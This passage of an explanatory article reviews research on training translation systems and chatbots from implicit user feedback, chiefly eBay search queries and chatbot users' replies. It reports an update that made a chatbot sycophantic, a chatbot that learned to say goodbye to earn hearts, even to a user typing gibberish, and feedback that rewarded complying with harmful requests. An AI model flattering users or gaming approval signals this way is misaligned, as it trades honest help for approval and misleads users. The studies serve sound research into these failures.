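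OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment does not isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed other things, including the use of memory. Before the release, users in a small trial had liked the model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a fault that users tended to reward, because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs ratings.

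Meta measured the effect of one such reward more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to messages. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained an estimator to predict hearts, using a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, each on at least a million user messages.

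| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also learned to say goodbye, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

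Meta's estimator did not have the problem that eBay's did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Han and colleagues found that the estimator was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. It also sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should have refused. More data or better prediction would not fix these errors, because hearts mostly reflect tone.

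*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in use, describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question but often rewarded the final answer, so estimators came to score long answers above clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so an estimator could predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. The developers concluded that the estimates were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Because of these biases and a failed experiment, they used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers.

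Users also give feedback in words, for instance by telling a chatbot that its answer was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such replies improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder test. When a stronger model used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answers, the results were not necessarily better than the answers the stronger model produced without it. As with the eBay titles, a system may improve by copying a better system's output even when users' opinions add little.

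## What search queries and clicks taught the system

Shoppers also gave eBay feedback through their searches, without rating anything. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, eBay stored the query, its English translation, and the title in both languages.

A mistake earlier in the search could make a record useless. For example, if the software mistranslated the query, the search could return the wrong products, and the shopper's words would not show how to translate those products' titles. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore removed records in which the query was identical in both languages, as a brand name would be, and records in which more than 90% of the words in the translated query were missing from the English title. The second filter was lenient, because a query of up to ten words passed if it shared a single word with the title. The two filters left 164,065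 records, 15% of those collected and more than twice the number of titles with star ratings.

### The shopper's own words as a measure

The researchers assumed that people who type a query want to find the product it describes, and that a title containing their words will probably satisfy them. They measured this overlap with query recall, the share of a query's words that appear in the translated title.

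Their example is the query "candado bicicleta", which eBay translated as "bicycle lock". One shopper clicked on a product called "New Bicycle Vibration Code Moped Lock Bike Cycling Security Alarm Sound Lock". Its Spanish title contains "bicicleta" twice, but instead of "candado" it has "bloqueo" (blocking) and "cerradura", which usually means a lock built into a door. One of the two query words appears, so the reported recall is 0.5.

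The published formulas don't produce this number. Both have the form

$$\text{recall}(y, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{match}(y_t, q)$$

where $\text{match}(y_t, q)$ is 1 if the title's word $y_t$ is in the query $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the number of words in the title. In the paper, $N$ is also the length of the title. The Spanish title has 16 words, two of which match, so the result is 0.125. In her thesis, Kreutzer divides by the length of the query instead, which gives 2/2 = 1 because the formula counts "bicicleta" twice. The researchers probably counted each query word once, since they describe titles with a recall of 1 as containing all the query words.

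Recall identifies a real fault in the bicycle lock title, but it also penalises good synonyms. Shoppers looking for makeup brushes typed "brochas", while eBay's production system wrote "pinceles", which is also correct.

### Rewarding single words

Minimum risk training, as used in MIX, gives one reward to a whole translation, so good and bad words get equal credit. A query makes it possible to reward words separately. W-MIX (called T-MIX in the thesis) gives each word a reward $\Delta$ of 1 if it matches the query and 0 if it doesn't. The reward part of its objective is

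$$R^{\text{W-MRT}}(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \; \sum_{\tilde{y} \in \mathcal{S}(x^{(s)})} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left[ q_\theta^{\alpha}\left(\tilde{y}_t \mid x^{(s)}, \tilde{y}_{<t}\right) \Delta(\tilde{y}_t) \right]$$

where $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$.

Exact matching would have missed many words, because shoppers misspell words and leave out accents. One typed "cajas plasticas para zapatos" (plastic boxes for shoes), omitting the accent in "plásticas". The researchers also accepted words spelled similarly to a query word. For words of up to ten letters, they allowed two changed, added or missing letters. The system writes in fragments of words, so a fragment counted as a match if it belonged to a matching word. The looser rule could also reward mistakes. For example, "falda" (skirt) would match "funda" (case), because they differ by only two letters.

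A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies the terms for all the words, so a single unmatched word makes the whole product zero. Nearly every full title contains words that the shopper didn't type, so nearly every sampled translation would get a reward of zero. The thesis repeats the formula without explaining this. The results suggest that the software did something else. If the reward had almost always been zero, W-MIX would have done little more than imitate the logged translations. But W-MIX scored 34.52 BLEU, compared with 31.89 for imitation alone. The researchers may have added the terms instead of multiplying them, but it is impossible to tell without the code.

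W-MIX also had to keep imitation in its training. Words outside the query earn no reward, so a system trained on the reward alone would learn to output only query words. For the bicycle lock, "candado bicicleta" would earn a perfect score even though it leaves out the alarm. Imitating complete logged titles trains the system to translate the rest.

### The results

The researchers measured BLEU and TER on the same 1,000 titles as before, and query recall on 2,000 other records from the search log. The recall figure for the model trained on human translations comes from Kreutzer's thesis.

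| Training | BLEU | TER | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no feedback | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 31.89 | 51.35 | – |
| MIX, only titles with all query words | 34.17 | 47.72 | – |
| MIX, random subset of equal size | 34.13 | 48.27 | – |
| MIX, whole search log | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| W-MIX, whole search log | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |
| MIX, all star-rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.92 |
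| MIX with human translations | 34.79 | 48.56 | 51.89 |

W-MIX raised query recall by 22 percentage points over the baseline. The text of both the paper and the thesis gives this gain as 12 points, which contradicts their tables.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the query reward. On the same log, plain MIX gained 6.01 BLEU over the baseline and W-MIX gained 6.14. Plain MIX also achieved about 17 of the 22 points gained in recall. The clearest effects of the query reward are therefore the remaining five points of recall and a TER reduction of about one edit per 100 words.

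It is doubtful whether the reward improved BLEU at all. According to the paper, the difference of 0.13 between W-MIX and plain MIX is statistically significant, but Kreutzer reports in her thesis that it is not.

The recall result is better evidence that the reward worked. The production system's own translations had a recall of 65.33%, so W-MIX used shoppers' words more often than the system it was imitating. W-MIX's advantage over the model trained on human translations is harder to interpret, because all the test records came from titles that shoppers had clicked on after reading the production system's translation. If shoppers were more likely to click on titles containing their own words, the test favours systems that write like the production system.

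In the title of a listing for a surgical drill, the baseline translated "drill" as "perforadora", a word for a drilling machine or a hole punch. W-MIX changed this to "taladro", the usual word for a drill, as did plain MIX when trained on the whole search log. Only W-MIX also corrected the translation of "attachment" from "adjuntos", the word for files attached to an email, to "accesorio".

Other words got worse. For the makeup brushes, W-MIX used the shoppers' word "brochas" but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation, where the production system had correctly written "base". None of the queries listed for this title mentioned foundation, so the reward could not help with that word. Two of the four queries were in English and contained "brushes", so matching the query could encourage the system to leave a word untranslated. In the title for plastic shoe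 boxes, W-MIX picked up "para" (for) from the query but omitted the word for women.

### Whether implicit feedback really did better

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that implicit feedback succeeded where star ratings failed. In her thesis, Kreutzer attributes this to the implicit feedback being less noisy. But the two experiments also differed in how the researchers used the feedback.

Neither kind of feedback helped much when the researchers used it to choose which translations the system should imitate. Training only on titles that contained every query word scored 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random selection of the same size. The results for five-star titles followed the same pattern.

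The query did better only when the researchers used it to score new translations word by word, which they couldn't do with star ratings. A query contains correct Spanish, usually from someone who speaks the language, so it is more like a fragment of a reference translation than a judgment. W-MIX's success may be due to this extra information about wording, and it doesn't show that people's behaviour is more reliable than their ratings. The researchers had experts check the star ratings but report no such check of the queries.

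The clicks contributed even less than the queries. They determined which records entered the log, but the researchers calculated the reward from the query alone. A shopper might have clicked because of the photograph or the price, and the log contained no titles that shoppers saw and ignored. Training on a random selection of displayed titles, clicked or not, would have shown whether the clicks mattered, but the researchers report no such experiment.

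Query recall was the training target and one of the measures of success, so some improvement in it was to be expected. The study includes no human evaluation of W-MIX's translations and no live test of whether shoppers found or bought more products with them. On BLEU, which does not depend on the queries, W-MIX scored only 0.05 points higher than MIX trained on the star-rated titles with the stars ignored.

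### Learning from chatbot users' replies

Shoppers type a query before they see the translation, so they can't use it to point out a mistake in the translation. Chatbot users often use their next message to point out a mistake, whether by correcting it, repeating a request or asking for something that was missing. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 train chatbots on these replies, which are implicit feedback because nobody asked for them.

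In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi used conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. They annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. To test whether this feedback was useful for training, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, once after reading the complaint and once from the original request alone. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers.

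| Conversations and model | MTBench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Using the complaints lowered all four scores on WildBench, a harder test whose questions are longer and more complex than the 80 in MTBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely. Rewarding praised answers could also encourage a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, because users sometimes praised it for doing so.

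Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such mixed results come partly from how researchers evaluate answers. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to favour changes in style over corrections of content.

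The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was low (kappa 0.24). A test in which the researchers planted errors in good answers provides stronger evidence, with agreement of 0.81. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions, so they haven't shown that training on feedback would bring the same benefit. They also left out about half of the complaints because these reflected one user's preferences. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is a good revision. But training a chatbot to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta would make it worse. This may help explain why complaints can improve an answer but harm a model trained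 on the result.

A method closer to W-MIX learns from the reply word by word. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reread its own answer with the user's next message in view. For each word $y_i$ of the answer, they calculate

$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model gives to the word based on the conversation so far, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability it gives when it also has the user's next message. Suppose that a user wanted only "yes" or "no", got a full sentence and complained. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.4 to 0.1, $A_i$ is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost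 nothing from it. Unlike W-MIX's reward, this signal can count against a word as well as for it.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. With randomly chosen conversations, it rose only to 50.7, and a score for difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but it also got slightly worse at the difficult questions.

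Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged chatbot answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, whereas imitation had produced most of the improvement at eBay. The quality of the logged outputs probably explains the difference. eBay's production system translated titles better than the baseline did, while many of the chatbot answers came from older models weaker than the one being trained.

Replies can also mislead a system when users are polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites the eBay study as evidence that implicit feedback can be more useful than star ratings, then examines what happens when a model learns from implicit signals every night. In most experiments, a small language model shopped in a simulated store. A separate model read the simulated users' reactions and chose which attempts to use for training.

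One version of this reader counted polite thanks as success. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three failed attempts on the first night, and its score fell from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3. It had mostly learned to stop buying anything. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by models trained on the true outcomes. With a stricter reader that accepted only clear verdicts on the result, four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The cause of that decline is unclear.

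A better reader of feedback can't help if users don't know whether the system succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the chatbot had done what they asked. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the misleading thanks probably explain only part of the decline. Similarly, an eBay shopper who reads no English may not realize that a fluent translated title describes the wrong product.

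Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do, such as buying, returning or cancelling, because actions "carry no courtesy". Purchases and returns are rarer than clicks and come later, but they might reveal more about a translation, since a buyer eventually sees whether the product matches its title.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a shopping assistant, LOFA, that learns from what users buy and write. A language model sorts users' replies by the kind of guidance they contain. Some replies state a requirement that the assistant could have inferred from the user's profile, while others reject a recommendation without giving a reason. The last answer in a conversation has no reply, so the developers label it with whether the user eventually bought something. They also keep unsuccessful conversations so the assistant can learn from recommendations that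 users turned down.
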